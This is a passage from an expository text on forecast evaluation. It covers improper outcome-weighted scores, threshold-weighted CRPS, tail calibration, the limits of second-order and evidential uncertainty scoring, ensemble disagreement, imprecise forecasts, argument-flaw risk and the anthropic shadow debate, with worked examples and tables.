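If ordinary days dominate the average score, an obvious remedy is to give extreme events more weight. People do this informally when they judge forecasters after a catastrophe. The L'Aquila earthquake of 2009 killed 309 people, and in 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists, who had not warned the public, of involuntary manslaughter. The Supreme Court acquitted them three years later. Lerch and colleagues use the case to introduce the forecaster's dilemma, which has a short mathematical explanation.

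Take a proper score $S_0(P,y)$ and multiply it by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome. If the true density is $g$, the expected weighted penalty is

$$\int w(y)\,g(y)\,S_0(P,y)\,dy$$

Apart from a constant factor, this is the expected value of $S_0$ in a different world, where outcomes have the density

$$g_w(y)=\frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{\int w(z)\,g(z)\,dz}$$

Since $S_0$ is proper, the best report is $g_w$, which differs from $g$ unless the weight is constant. The weighted score is therefore improper. If the true chance of a flood is 10% and an evaluator counts flood days ten times as much as dry ones, the best report is 1/1.9, or about 53%. If the evaluator counts only flood days, the best report is 100%.

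Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases to see how much this matters. Each outcome came from a normal distribution with variance 2/3 and a mean that changed from case to case. One forecaster knew the mean and reported the correct distribution. Another ignored it and always reported the long-run distribution of outcomes. A third, the "extremist", knew the mean but added 2.5 to it.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, largest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
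|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores by far the worst over all cases but the best on the largest 5% of outcomes. This effect depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When Lerch and colleagues made the noise small, the correct forecast also came first on the extremes, because it was then close to the actual outcome. The danger of a misleading ranking is greatest for events such as earthquakes and recessions, where even the best forecast leaves a wide range of outcomes open.

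They found the same reversal in real forecasts of the American economy from 1985 to mid-2011. Of four models, one whose parameters and volatility changed over time had the best CRPS for both growth and inflation. But the simplest model scored better when only the tenth or so of quarters with the weakest growth were counted. On the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models appeared to forecast better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes little sense except as an effect of selecting quarters by outcome. Evaluations of weather forecasts on record-breaking days also select by outcome.

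An evaluator can safely select days by their forecast, because an honest forecaster will pass such a test on average. For example, the evaluator can take all the days when someone forecast a high chance of flooding and check how often it flooded.

### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

The last column of the table comes from a score that emphasises extremes and remains proper. The CRPS adds up Brier scores over every threshold $z$. The threshold-weighted version gives some thresholds more weight than others:

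$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}w(z)\,\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

The weight now depends on $z$, which the evaluator fixes in advance, instead of on the outcome $y$. Each Brier score in the sum is proper, so the weighted sum is proper too. Evaluators often set $w(z)$ to 1 above some threshold $r$ and 0 below it.

For the earlier ensemble forecast with two members, 10 mm and 20 mm of rain, setting $r$ to 15 mm gives a penalty of 5 × 0.25 + 10 × 1 = 11.25 mm if 30 mm falls. If no rain falls, the penalty is still 1.25 mm, because the forecast put half its probability on 20 mm, which is above $r$. The score therefore includes calm days and penalizes an exaggerating forecaster on every one of them. In the simulation, this puts the extremist back in last place, but the perfect forecaster leads the long-run forecaster by only 0.001.

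Taillardat and colleagues show that the choice of threshold can change the ranking. A forecaster could therefore pick a threshold that ranks their own forecasts higher. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues recommend letting the people who use the forecasts choose it.

Researchers disagree about how much such weighting helps. Lerch and colleagues tested how often different scores identify the better of two forecasts in a limited sample, and weighted scores did not consistently beat unweighted ones. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, shows that when one of two candidate distributions is the true one, the most powerful test compares their likelihoods over all the data, which amounts to using the unweighted logarithmic score. A score that ignores outcomes below the threshold therefore loses evidence about which candidate is right.

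That argument assumes that a forecaster who is right overall is also the one to trust on the extremes. *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample. A vase holds one silver, two orange and three blue balls, and Jim wins a car if he draws silver. He believes the numbers are one, four and one, while Pam believes they are two, one and three. Pam has the better expected logarithmic score, by 0.20 nats, because she is right about the blue balls, but Jim is right about the chance of winning the car.

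De Punder and colleagues focus on what matters to Jim by censoring, which means they relabel every outcome outside the region of interest as "other" and then apply an ordinary score. Censoring keeps the region's total probability and the shape of the distribution inside it. They also prove a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma for this restricted question, in which the censored likelihood gives the most powerful test. Their disagreement with Lerch and colleagues is partly about which question to ask, and censoring is the better fit for someone who cares only about floods.

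When nothing in the sample exceeds the threshold, however, the threshold-weighted CRPS has no outcomes left to use. With all the weight above $r$, the penalty in each case is then

$$\int_r^{\infty}\big(1-F(z)\big)^2\,dz$$

which depends only on the forecast, and the lighter tail always wins. This is the 37% case of the flood forecaster again. Lerch and colleagues demonstrated it with samples of 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution. They compared a normal forecast, whose tail is too light, with a half-and-half mixture of the normal and the truth. The mixture is the better forecast, but as they raised the threshold, their tests with threshold-weighted scores favoured the normal forecast more and more often.

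### Checking the tail for calibration

Instead of asking which forecaster is better, an evaluator can ask whether one forecaster's statements about extremes are reliable. Allen and colleagues call this property tail calibration and split it into occurrence and severity. For forecasts $F_i$, outcomes $y_i$ and a high threshold $t$, the occurrence ratio is

$$\frac{\text{number of cases with } y_i>t}{\sum_i\big(1-F_i(t)\big)}$$

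The denominator is the number of exceedances the forecasts implied. If the forecasts for a year add up to 8 days with more than 15 mm of rain and 12 such days occur, the ratio is 1.5, and the forecasts understated the danger.

Severity concerns how far beyond the threshold the outcomes go. For each case with $y_i>t$, the evaluator computes

$$z_i=\frac{F_i(y_i)-F_i(t)}{1-F_i(t)}$$

A value of 0.9 means that, given that the rain passed the threshold, the forecast gave a 10% chance of more rain than fell. If the forecasts are reliable, the values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 1 indicate that the forecast's tail is too light. Formally, tail calibration requires the occurrence ratio to approach 1 and the $z$ values to approach an even spread as $t$ rises toward the upper endpoint. In practice, evaluators check a few high thresholds.

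The occurrence ratio and the severity check are both necessary. Allen and colleagues describe a forecaster who gets the total number of exceedances right but doesn't know which days are dangerous. The occurrence ratio is perfect, but the extremes fall on days for which the forecast allowed only small excesses, so nearly all the $z$ values are close to 1 at high thresholds. The severity check selects cases by outcome, but it doesn't reward exaggeration as a restricted score does, because it compares those outcomes with the forecast's own predictions for them. A forecaster who always predicts calamity also inflates the denominator of the occurrence ratio on every calm day.

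Tail calibration can reveal faults that don't show up in average scores. Allen and colleagues evaluated 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. The forecasts started from ECMWF's raw ensemble of 51 simulations, which gives zero probability to anything above its highest member. The researchers turned the ensemble into smooth distributions by fitting either a logistic distribution or a generalised extreme value distribution, which can have a heavier tail, and minimised the CRPS in both cases. The logistic version had the better CRPS, by about 1%, but its tail was clearly too light. At 10 mm and 15 mm it failed tests of occurrence and severity with p-values of practically zero.

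The extreme value version did much better, and Allen and colleagues judge it tail calibrated. At the usual 5% level, however, it failed the severity test at 5 and 10 mm and narrowly failed the occurrence test at 15 mm. These tests assume that cases are independent, which is doubtful when the same storm hits neighbouring stations, so the exact p-values deserve little weight.

A forecaster can be tail calibrated without being informative. For example, someone who issues the long-run distribution of rainfall every day passes the basic check but gives no warning of any particular storm. The check therefore complements a proper score but cannot replace it, in either evaluation or training.

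The study's threshold of fifteen millimetres is roughly the 99.5th percentile of daily rain at these stations. Around 400 cases exceed it, but it is only about a tenth of what fell on Dubai Airport in April 2024. Allen and colleagues describe the choice of threshold as a compromise between reaching the tail and keeping enough data. Above the largest outcome in the sample there are no data, so the occurrence ratio is zero whether the forecasts gave such an event one chance in a hundred or one in a billion, and there are no $z$ values to examine.

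Results at 15 mm provide evidence about 150 mm only with an added assumption. The usual one, from extreme value theory, is that excesses over a high enough threshold follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which has one parameter for scale and one for shape. Allen and colleagues show that if this assumption holds and the forecasts share this form, tail calibration amounts to having the correct shape and scale, and moderate extremes then provide information about severe ones. But 15 mm may not be high enough for the approximation to work, and the storms that bring 150 mm may form differently.

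## Whether a forecaster can learn to report its own ignorance

A forecast of a 50% chance of heads may be based on 1,000 tosses of the coin, 500 of them heads, or on no tosses at all. Both forecasts receive a Brier penalty of 0.25 and a logarithmic penalty of 0.69 whichever way the next toss lands, so an ordinary score gives a forecaster no reason to report how much evidence its forecast is based on.

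An ordinary, first-order forecast gives one value for the probability $\theta$, whereas a second-order forecast is a distribution $Q$ over all the values $\theta$ might have. A second-order forecast can therefore distinguish an untossed coin from one that has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses. Starting from a uniform prior, $Q$ for the untossed coin is spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.29. After the 1,000 tosses, the standard deviation is 0.016, and 95% of $Q$ lies between 0.47 and 0.53.

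An analyst can calculate $Q$ for a coin with pen and paper, but the equivalent calculation for a large neural network is infeasible. Some developers therefore train the network to output $Q$ directly, an approach called evidential deep learning. For a yes-or-no event, the network outputs the two parameters of a beta distribution and is trained to minimise a penalty on past cases. It is difficult to find a penalty that makes the reported uncertainty match what the data warrant.

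### Outcomes without probabilities

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) attribute the difficulty to the training record, which shows whether it rained but never the probability of rain. To learn $Q$ as it learns an ordinary distribution, a forecaster would need a sample of different values of $\theta$, which cannot exist because each coin has a single fixed $\theta$. There is no true $Q$ in the world because $Q$ describes a state of knowledge about $\theta$.

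Developers have tried to get round this by averaging an ordinary penalty over $Q$. If $Q$ has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the average Brier penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\,(\theta-y)^2=(m-y)^2+v$$

The first term is the ordinary penalty for forecasting $m$, and the second penalizes any doubt. A forecaster who knows nothing about the coin receives a penalty of 0.25 + 0.083 for saying so, but only 0.25 for claiming to be certain that the coin is fair. Over a whole record, a forecaster always gets the lowest penalty by reporting complete certainty that $\theta$ equals the observed frequency. After a single toss that lands heads, the report with the lowest penalty is that the coin will certainly land heads every time. The logarithmic score and other convex penalties have the same effect.

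The usual remedy adds a cost for certainty:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\big[S(\theta,y_j)\big]+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q,Q_0)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far $Q$ departs from a reference distribution $Q_0$, usually the uniform one. The developer chooses $\lambda$. If a share $h$ of $n$ tosses landed heads, a general solution from Bengs and colleagues implies that the best report under the logarithmic score is a beta distribution with parameters $1+h/\lambda$ and $1+(1-h)/\lambda$. Bayesian updating from a uniform prior would give $1+hn$ and $1+(1-h)n$. The forecaster therefore reports the uncertainty that would be appropriate after $1/\lambda$ tosses, whatever the value of $n$.

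| Tosses, half of them heads | Warranted standard deviation | Reported, $\lambda=0$ | Reported, $\lambda=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.139 | 0 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.049 | 0 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.049 |

With $\lambda=0.01$ the report is too confident after 10 tosses, right after 100 and too doubtful after 10,000.

Bengs and colleagues state two minimum requirements for a penalty, assuming independent tosses of one coin. First, expected uncertainty should never rise as tosses accumulate, and should fall at some point. Second, $Q$ should settle on the true $\theta$ with unlimited data. They prove that averaging a convex penalty violates the first requirement. With the added term, a $\lambda$ that is too small also violates the first, and one that is too large violates the second. Their proofs allow for a range of acceptable values in between, but no such range exists for the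 coin under the logarithmic score, because any fixed $\lambda$ above zero leaves some uncertainty however much data there is.

Setting $\lambda$ to $1/n$ would fix the problem in the coin example. The three researchers consider letting $\lambda$ shrink as data accumulate, but object that someone outside the learner would then control how much uncertainty it reports. Weather forecasting also has no single $n$ that applies to every kind of day. A record may hold thousands of mild days and two violent ones, so a $\lambda$ that suits the mild days would overstate what is known about the violent ones.

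Their simulation gave somewhat more favorable results. With the Brier score and $\lambda=0.1$, the reported doubt about a fair coin shrank steadily between 10 and 100,000 tosses. The published values match a calculation that applies the penalty for certainty once to the whole record instead of once per toss, which makes the method behave much like Bayesian inference. Even so, the amount of doubt reported depended largely on $\lambda$. They measured doubt by the entropy of $Q$, which in their units runs from 0 for complete certainty to 9.97 for complete ignorance. After 100 tosses it was 0 with $\lambda=0.00001$, 6.5 with $\lambda=0.1$ and 9.7 with $\lambda=10$.

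### Could another penalty work?

These results concern particular penalties, and someone might still invent a better one. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore asked whether any penalty $L(R,y)$ could give a forecaster with belief $Q$ a reason to report $R=Q$. They define the expected penalty by first drawing $\theta$ from the belief and then drawing the outcome from $\theta$. For a yes-or-no event this comes to

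$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\big[\theta L(R,1)+(1-\theta)L(R,0)\big]=\bar\theta\,L(R,1)+(1-\bar\theta)\,L(R,0)$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the mean of $Q$. Nothing else about the belief affects the result. Someone certain that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it both have a mean of 1/2, so they expect the same penalty from every possible report. If reporting certainty were the uniquely best choice for the first person, it would also be the uniquely best choice for the second. No second-order penalty of this kind can be strictly proper.

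A weaker kind of propriety is still possible. An evaluator could apply the Brier score to the mean of $R$ and ignore the rest. Reports with the same mean would then get the same score, whether they expressed honest doubt or false certainty. Bengs and colleagues prove more general theorems about broad classes of penalty, including those already in use, but acknowledge that their results "do not completely exclude existence". The argument from the mean applies without exception, but only to strict propriety.

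This result depends on scoring one outcome at a time. If the evaluator tosses each coin twice, the chance of two heads is 1/4 for the coin known to be fair and 1/3 for the one never tossed before, because the average of $\theta^2$ over a uniform distribution is 1/3. A proper score for pairs of tosses can therefore distinguish the two beliefs. But in most machine learning, as the 2022 paper points out, the data contain at most one outcome for each exact input. The atmosphere never returns to exactly the same state, so a forecaster has to treat outcomes from similar states as tosses of the same coin. If the record contains no similar states, the evaluator has no pairs to score.

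### A test of evidential networks

Evidential networks might still report their uncertainty sensibly in practice, despite the faults in their penalties. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) built a standard to test this in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* They drew 100 training sets from the same artificial process, trained an ordinary network on each and recorded how much the forecasts for each input varied. Ideally, an evidential network trained on just one of those sets would report about the same spread.

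The process produced a "yes" with probability $0.5+0.4\sin 2\pi x$ and a "no" otherwise. The researchers trained the networks on inputs between 0 and 0.5, where the probability is never below 50%, but also examined forecasts for inputs from 0.5 to 1, where it falls as low as 10%. Networks trained on the averaged penalty alone reported almost complete certainty. With $\lambda=0.01$, the intervals were wider but still far from the standard, especially at inputs beyond the training data. Other values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.5 produced a similar pattern.

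Jürgens and colleagues explain that $\lambda$ sets an "uncertainty budget", the total doubt that the network distributes over its training inputs. Doubt about inputs between 0.5 and 1 doesn't count toward that total. The equal-likelihood proof therefore applies to estimates of ignorance as well as to forecasts. If two networks assign the same doubt to each training input, they receive the same penalty, whatever they assign to other inputs.

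A second family of methods scores only the mean of $Q$. A beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1 then gets the same penalty as one with both equal to 500, because both have a mean of 0.5, although the first represents complete ignorance and the second near-certainty. In 40 training runs of such a network on the same 1,000 cases, from different random starting values, the estimated parameters varied widely.

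Evidential networks have nevertheless done well at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Jürgens and colleagues point out that this task only requires ranking unfamiliar inputs as more uncertain than familiar ones. A flood forecaster could use such a ranking to tell that today's weather is unusual, but not whether the chance of a flood might be 1% or 30%.

The spread of the 100 networks' forecasts is an imperfect standard, and the researchers don't regard it as the true epistemic uncertainty. It shows how much a forecast depends on which training sample was drawn. None of the 100 training sets contained an input above 0.5, so the spread would not reveal a mistake that all the networks made in that range.

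### Disagreement between networks

The most common alternative to training a forecaster to report its ignorance is to compare several forecasters. In a Bayesian neural network, the developer starts with a prior over the network's parameters and uses the data to narrow it to a posterior. Parameter settings drawn from that posterior should give similar forecasts where the data determine the answer and different ones elsewhere. For large networks, developers have to approximate the posterior. One method, Monte Carlo dropout, makes several forecasts with one network, switching off randomly chosen neurons each time. A deep ensemble instead consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting values. Each member issues its own probability, unlike the members of a weather ensemble, which are simulated outcomes.

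Researchers usually measure the disagreement by mutual information, which is the entropy of the average forecast minus the average entropy of the members' forecasts. If one member gives a 10% probability of a flood and another gives 90%, the average is 50%, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each member's forecast has an entropy of 0.325, so the mutual information is 0.368. If both members give 50%, the mutual information is zero, and all the uncertainty is counted as chance.

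Disagreement between two ensemble members is also zero if both forecast 0.1% and both are wrong. Suppose many engineers each take 100 separate readings of seepage below 5 m and fit a straight line. The regression formula gives their forecasts for a river at 10 m a standard deviation of only about 26 cubic metres around 2,000, though the levee overflows and the true figure is vastly larger. Separate samples protect the group against bad luck in any one set of readings, but not against the shared assumption that the line continues. Members of a deep ensemble usually have even more in common, since they share a training set as well as an architecture. In the experiment by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues that withheld strong storms from training, all the ensemble members missed the storm.

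Measured disagreement can go wrong even on familiar kinds of data. Fellaji and colleagues, whose finding about larger networks came up earlier, trained classifiers on three standard sets of images. They varied the amount of training data from 0.5% of each set to all of it, and the hidden layers from 128 and 64 neurons to 2,048 and 1,024. Besides the expected rise with network size, they checked whether epistemic uncertainty fell with each step up in data. For CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, they found:

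| Method | Steps where more data lowered uncertainty | Steps where a larger network raised it | Detection of unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 77% | 12% | 69% |
| Evidential network | 92% | 6% | 70% |
| Deep ensemble | 42% | 15% | 69% |
| Conflictual ensemble | 98% | 100% | 74% |

The last column is the chance that a model assigned more uncertainty to an image of a house number than to a familiar photograph. The training data contained no images of house numbers. Guessing would give 50%.

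Some methods gave their lowest estimates of uncertainty when trained on the fewest images. With so little data, the networks' forecasts had hardly moved from their similar starting points, so they disagreed little. Fellaji and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian mutual information falls on average as independent cases arrive, and they attribute the failures to poor approximations of the posterior. The result holds only on average because a single surprise can rightly increase uncertainty, as a flood barrier's first failure would after 1,000 successful closings. Fellaji and colleagues could not explain why larger networks disagreed less.

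A proposed remedy, the conflictual loss, makes each member of the ensemble lean toward a different class. For every 20 real training examples, a member in effect sees one fake example of the class it favors. When real data are scarce, these leanings dominate and the members disagree, but the disagreement shrinks as data are added. The conflictual loss restored both expected trends almost perfectly without reducing accuracy. It helped less with detecting unfamiliar images. On handwritten digits, the ordinary deep ensemble detected them slightly better, at 88% against 86%.

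The restored disagreement comes from a prior that the researchers chose, and that prior would work poorly for rare events. Suppose a flood has a true probability of one in 1,000, and an ensemble has two members, one leaning toward "flood" and the other toward "no flood". Because the number of fake examples grows in proportion to the number of real ones, the first member would forecast about 4.9% no matter how long the record is. The average forecast would be about 2.5%, or about 25 times the true probability. A much weaker leaning would avoid this, but someone would have to choose it with the rarity of floods in mind.

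### Scoring a range of probabilities

Forecasters could instead report a set of probabilities, such as "between 50% and 70%", as Manchingal and colleagues recommend. These imprecise forecasts face a similar obstacle. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove that no strictly proper score for them exists if the forecaster knows nothing about how the forecast will be used. In that case, a score can be weakly proper only if it scores every report the same. For a score to be proper, they require the honest report to do at least as well as any other under every probability in the set. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is between 50% and 70% cannot rank the possible reports this way, since one may be better if the chance is 50% and another if it is 70%.

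Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, reply that such forecasts can be scored once the evaluator specifies a decision problem and a data model, an idealised description of how the outcomes are generated. In their main data model, each outcome has its own probability from a given set, as if the outcomes were tosses of coins with different biases. The recipient of a forecast takes the action whose worst-case expected loss, given the forecast, is smallest. The forecaster's penalty is the loss from that action, which the evaluator averages under the worst probability in the data model's set.

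Suppose the chance of a flood varies between 5% and 20%. A town loses 1 if it evacuates, and 10 if it stays and the flood comes. If it receives the full range, it evacuates, because staying has an expected loss of 2 in the worst case. It would also evacuate if the forecast were exactly 20%, so the two reports get the same score. A nearby farmer is thinking of planting a crop that needs floodwater. He loses 10 if he plants and no flood comes, and 9 if he leaves the field empty. If he receives the full range, he leaves the field empty, because planting has an expected loss of 9.5 in his worst case, a 5% chance of flood. If the forecast were exactly 20%, he would plant. His decision, unlike the town's, therefore reveals the false precision of the 20% forecast.

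Fröhlich and Williamson prove the general versions of both observations. Reporting the true set never scores worse than any other report, but every decision problem has some true set for which a single probability would score just as well. For every report that differs in substance from the true set, there is also a decision problem where the true set scores strictly better. Reporting a range is therefore useful when a forecast serves many different users, but it may have no advantage for one user whose losses are known in advance.

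Singh and colleagues recover strict propriety for a single user by adding randomness. The user promises the forecaster a share of the proceeds from the decision, but draws the random weights for combining the two ends of the range only after receiving the forecast. If the draw might put nearly all the weight on either end, the forecaster has a reason to report both ends correctly. The proof requires a decision in which each probability has its own best action, so it does not cover a simple choice between evacuating and staying. The forecaster must also judge the prospects by the same random weights as the user.

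*Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek, 2023) describes a forecast by the bets it recommends. Its scores average two kinds of error, roughly endorsing bad bets and failing to endorse good ones. Konek aims to show that for any coherent imprecise forecast, an evaluator can construct a score under which no rival does better in every possible outcome. The score then reflects how the evaluator weighs the two errors, which is a judgement about caution that cannot be determined from any record of outcomes.

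These replies show that forecasters can have good reason to report a range, but that the reason has to come from outside the record. They also leave the original question about ignorance largely open. In Fröhlich and Williamson's main data model, the range describes real variation from one outcome to the next, and they leave adding uncertainty about the process itself as an open problem. Singh and colleagues' proposed score encourages forecasters to state the range they already believe, even if it is too narrow. An engineer who is sure that the seepage line continues to 10 m would expect the best score for saying exactly that.

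## Why ignorance about rare events raises tail risk

A town deciding whether to strengthen its flood barrier has to compare the cost with the expected loss, which is the probability of a failure multiplied by the damage it would do. If the town is unsure of that probability, it should average the estimates from every hypothesis it takes seriously, weighted by how likely it thinks each hypothesis is. For a rare disaster, this average can be far higher than the estimate that everyone considers most likely.

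### A small doubt about a small probability

Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that the barrier has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in any year. She gives the other 10% of her credence to an analysis that puts the chance at one in 1,000. The average is

$$0.9\times 0.000001+0.1\times 0.001=0.0001009$$

or about one in 10,000, a hundred times her favoured estimate. If a failure would cost 10 billion dollars, the expected loss is about a million dollars a year instead of 10,000. The analysis that she thinks is probably wrong accounts for 99% of it.

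Ignorance does not always raise an estimate. A forecaster torn equally between 40% and 60% would average them to 50%. But an estimate of one in a million can be too high by at most one in a million, while it can be too low by far more. If she gave 90% credence to one in a million and 10% to one in 1,000, her doubt would raise the average to about one in 10,000, roughly 100 times the estimate she favoured. If she swapped those credences, her doubt would lower the average by only 10% from one in 1,000.

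A clean record reduces the problem slowly. After 1,000 years without a failure, her credence in the pessimistic analysis would fall from 10% to about 4%, and her average estimate would still be 40 times the favoured one.

For a single barrier, only the average probability matters. An insurer that covers 10,000 such barriers also has to worry about tail risk, the chance of losses far above the average. If each barrier failed independently with a known probability of 0.0001009 a year, the insurer would expect about one failure a year, with a 0.4% chance of five or more. Under the engineer's two hypotheses, it would still expect about one, but the chance of five or more would be 9.7%. The chance is higher because the pessimistic analysis, if right, applies to every barrier, and about ten would then fail each year.

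The usual training method keeps only the setting of a forecaster's parameters that best fits past cases. The resulting forecast is like the engineer's one-in-a-million estimate with the 10% doubt left out, and this omission barely worsens the average score.

### When the calculation may be wrong

The engineer had a rival analysis to consider, but a calculation can be wrong even if nobody has proposed an alternative. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same averaging to this possibility. Let $r$ be the risk of catastrophe that an assessment calculates, $\varepsilon$ the chance that its argument is flawed, and $u$ the chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then

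$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r+\varepsilon\,u$$

The assessment provides only $r$. Suppose $r$ is one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed ($\varepsilon$), and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is flawed ($u$), the total risk is just over one in a million. Refining the calculation of $r$ cannot bring the total below $\varepsilon u$.

Serious flaws in scientific work are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. Physicists have made serious errors too. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 megatons because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

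Their main test case is the safety of particle colliders. One influential analysis put the risk that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider would produce a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one flaw would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities under $10^{-40}$ in a talk about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. Anyone who allows for a flaw in the argument can treat that figure as zero, because the other term in the formula will determine the total.

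The size of the correction depends on $u$, the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument fails, and Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what it is. If the argument is flawed, we return to the probability we would have assigned without it, so disaster may still be unlikely. That probability is negligible for dropping a pencil, but Ord and colleagues think that going below 0.15% without a further argument would be overly bold for a collider that creates unfamiliar conditions. Someone who started with a much lower figure would need a much smaller correction.

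Independent arguments help more than extra precision in one argument. If two arguments each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The Large Hadron Collider's safety case used three arguments about black holes, with the second and third each meant to hold if the previous one failed.

A learned forecaster's probability is also conditional on the patterns in its training data still holding. The engineer who measured seepage through a levee used a line to predict 2,000 cubic metres of water with the river at 10 m. If she gives 10% credence to an overflow that would bring 10 million cubic metres, the expected volume is about 1 million cubic metres.

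### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Part of the case for the safety of particle colliders is that the Earth has survived so far. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that such evidence is biased, because if a past catastrophe had killed all observers, nobody would be here to find it in the Earth's record. It concludes that estimates based on observed frequencies systematically understate the risk of such events.

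Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, examines their main example. Before each generation there is a chance $P$ of a supervolcanic eruption, and life survives an eruption with probability $Q=0.1$. If $P$ is 1/2, the proportion of generations with an eruption, among histories in which life survives, is

$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}=\frac{0.05}{0.55}=\frac{1}{11}$$

Eruptions therefore happen 5.5 times as often as the survivors' record shows. Ćirković and colleagues use this ratio to measure how badly the record can mislead.

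Thomas replies that this calculation starts from a known $P$, whereas the survivors know the record and want to infer $P$. Suppose they find two eruptions in 22 generations, neither of them fatal. The probability of this record is proportional to

$$P^2(1-P)^{20}\times Q^2$$

The factor $Q^2$ does not depend on $P$, so it cannot favour one value of $P$ over another. What remains is the formula for a coin that landed heads twice in 22 tosses, and it is largest at $P=1/11$, the observed frequency. Two effects cancel:

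| Evidence | Probability if $P=1/2$ | Probability if $P=1/11$ | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived 22 generations | 1 in 515,000 | 15% | 1/11, by 79,000 to 1 |
| Two eruptions, given survival | 28% | 1.9% | 1/2, by 15 to 1 |
| Both together | 1 in 1.8 million | 0.28% | 1/11, by about 5,200 to 1 |

Thomas thinks the argument for a bias considers only the middle row and neglects the evidence that survival provides. He compares the survivors with a Martian who watches the Earth from safety. Only the Martian could have seen a fatal eruption, but both have the same evidence about $P$, so they should reach the same estimate.

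Selection does cause bias when survival provides no evidence. If a researcher looks for centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none of them died of a heart attack at 60 is no evidence about the diet. If the researcher had instead picked them at random when they were young, their survival would be strong evidence about it. The dispute is over which case human history resembles.

Thomas needs a contested premise to treat it like the random sample. Some philosophers think people should start by imagining they don't know who they are, and that finding out shifts their credence between worlds with few people and worlds with many. Since eruptions affect how many people ever live, that step could change the estimate of $P$. Thomas prefers to match credence to known chances in ordinary situations and accept whatever answers follow in such strange ones. His position seems stronger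 to me only in that it leaves ordinary reasoning about coins intact; it does not settle the wider philosophical dispute.

Even if Thomas is right, a history without fatal catastrophes can only rule out high rates of them. Ord and colleagues treat the neglect of observer selection as a demonstrated flaw in the earlier collider argument, but on Thomas's analysis it may not have been a flaw. Experts still disagree about this, which is a reason to doubt that anyone can put the chance of a flaw in such arguments near zero.

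### Thin tails become thick when the spread is unknown

Uncertainty about a whole distribution works in the same way as uncertainty about one probability. Suppose a river's highest levels in ten successive years average 3 m, with a standard deviation $s$ of 0.5 m, and that yearly peaks follow a normal distribution. For next year's peak $y$, define the standardised value

$$t=\frac{y-\bar{y}}{s\sqrt{1+1/n}}$$

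where $\bar{y}$ is the average of the $n=10$ peaks. A peak of 5.1 m has a $t$ of 4. If the true standard deviation $\sigma$ were known to equal $s$, $t$ would follow the standard normal distribution, and the chance of a value above 4 would be 0.00003.

Ten peaks do not determine $\sigma$ that well. Under the usual prior for representing ignorance about a mean and a standard deviation, $(n-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ has a chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The forecast averages the normal tail over the possible values of $\sigma$:

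$$P(t>4)=\mathbb{E}\left[P\left(Z>\frac{4s}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. If $\sigma$ is twice $s$, the river needs to rise only two true standard deviations to reach 5.1 m, which has a 2.3% chance. There is about a 1.3% chance that $\sigma$ is at least that large. This possibility alone contributes 0.0003, ten times the entire tail of the known normal. Averaging over every value of $\sigma$ produces a Student-t distribution with nine degrees of freedom, whose density is proportional to $(1+t^2/9)^{-5}$. The chance of a value above 4 is then about 0.0016.

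| Standardised value exceeds | $\sigma$ known | 100 observations | 10 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 41 | 1 in 26 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 640 |
| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 60 million | 1 in 9,900 |

More data shrinks the difference at any fixed value, but for any finite sample the ratio between the tails grows without limit further out.

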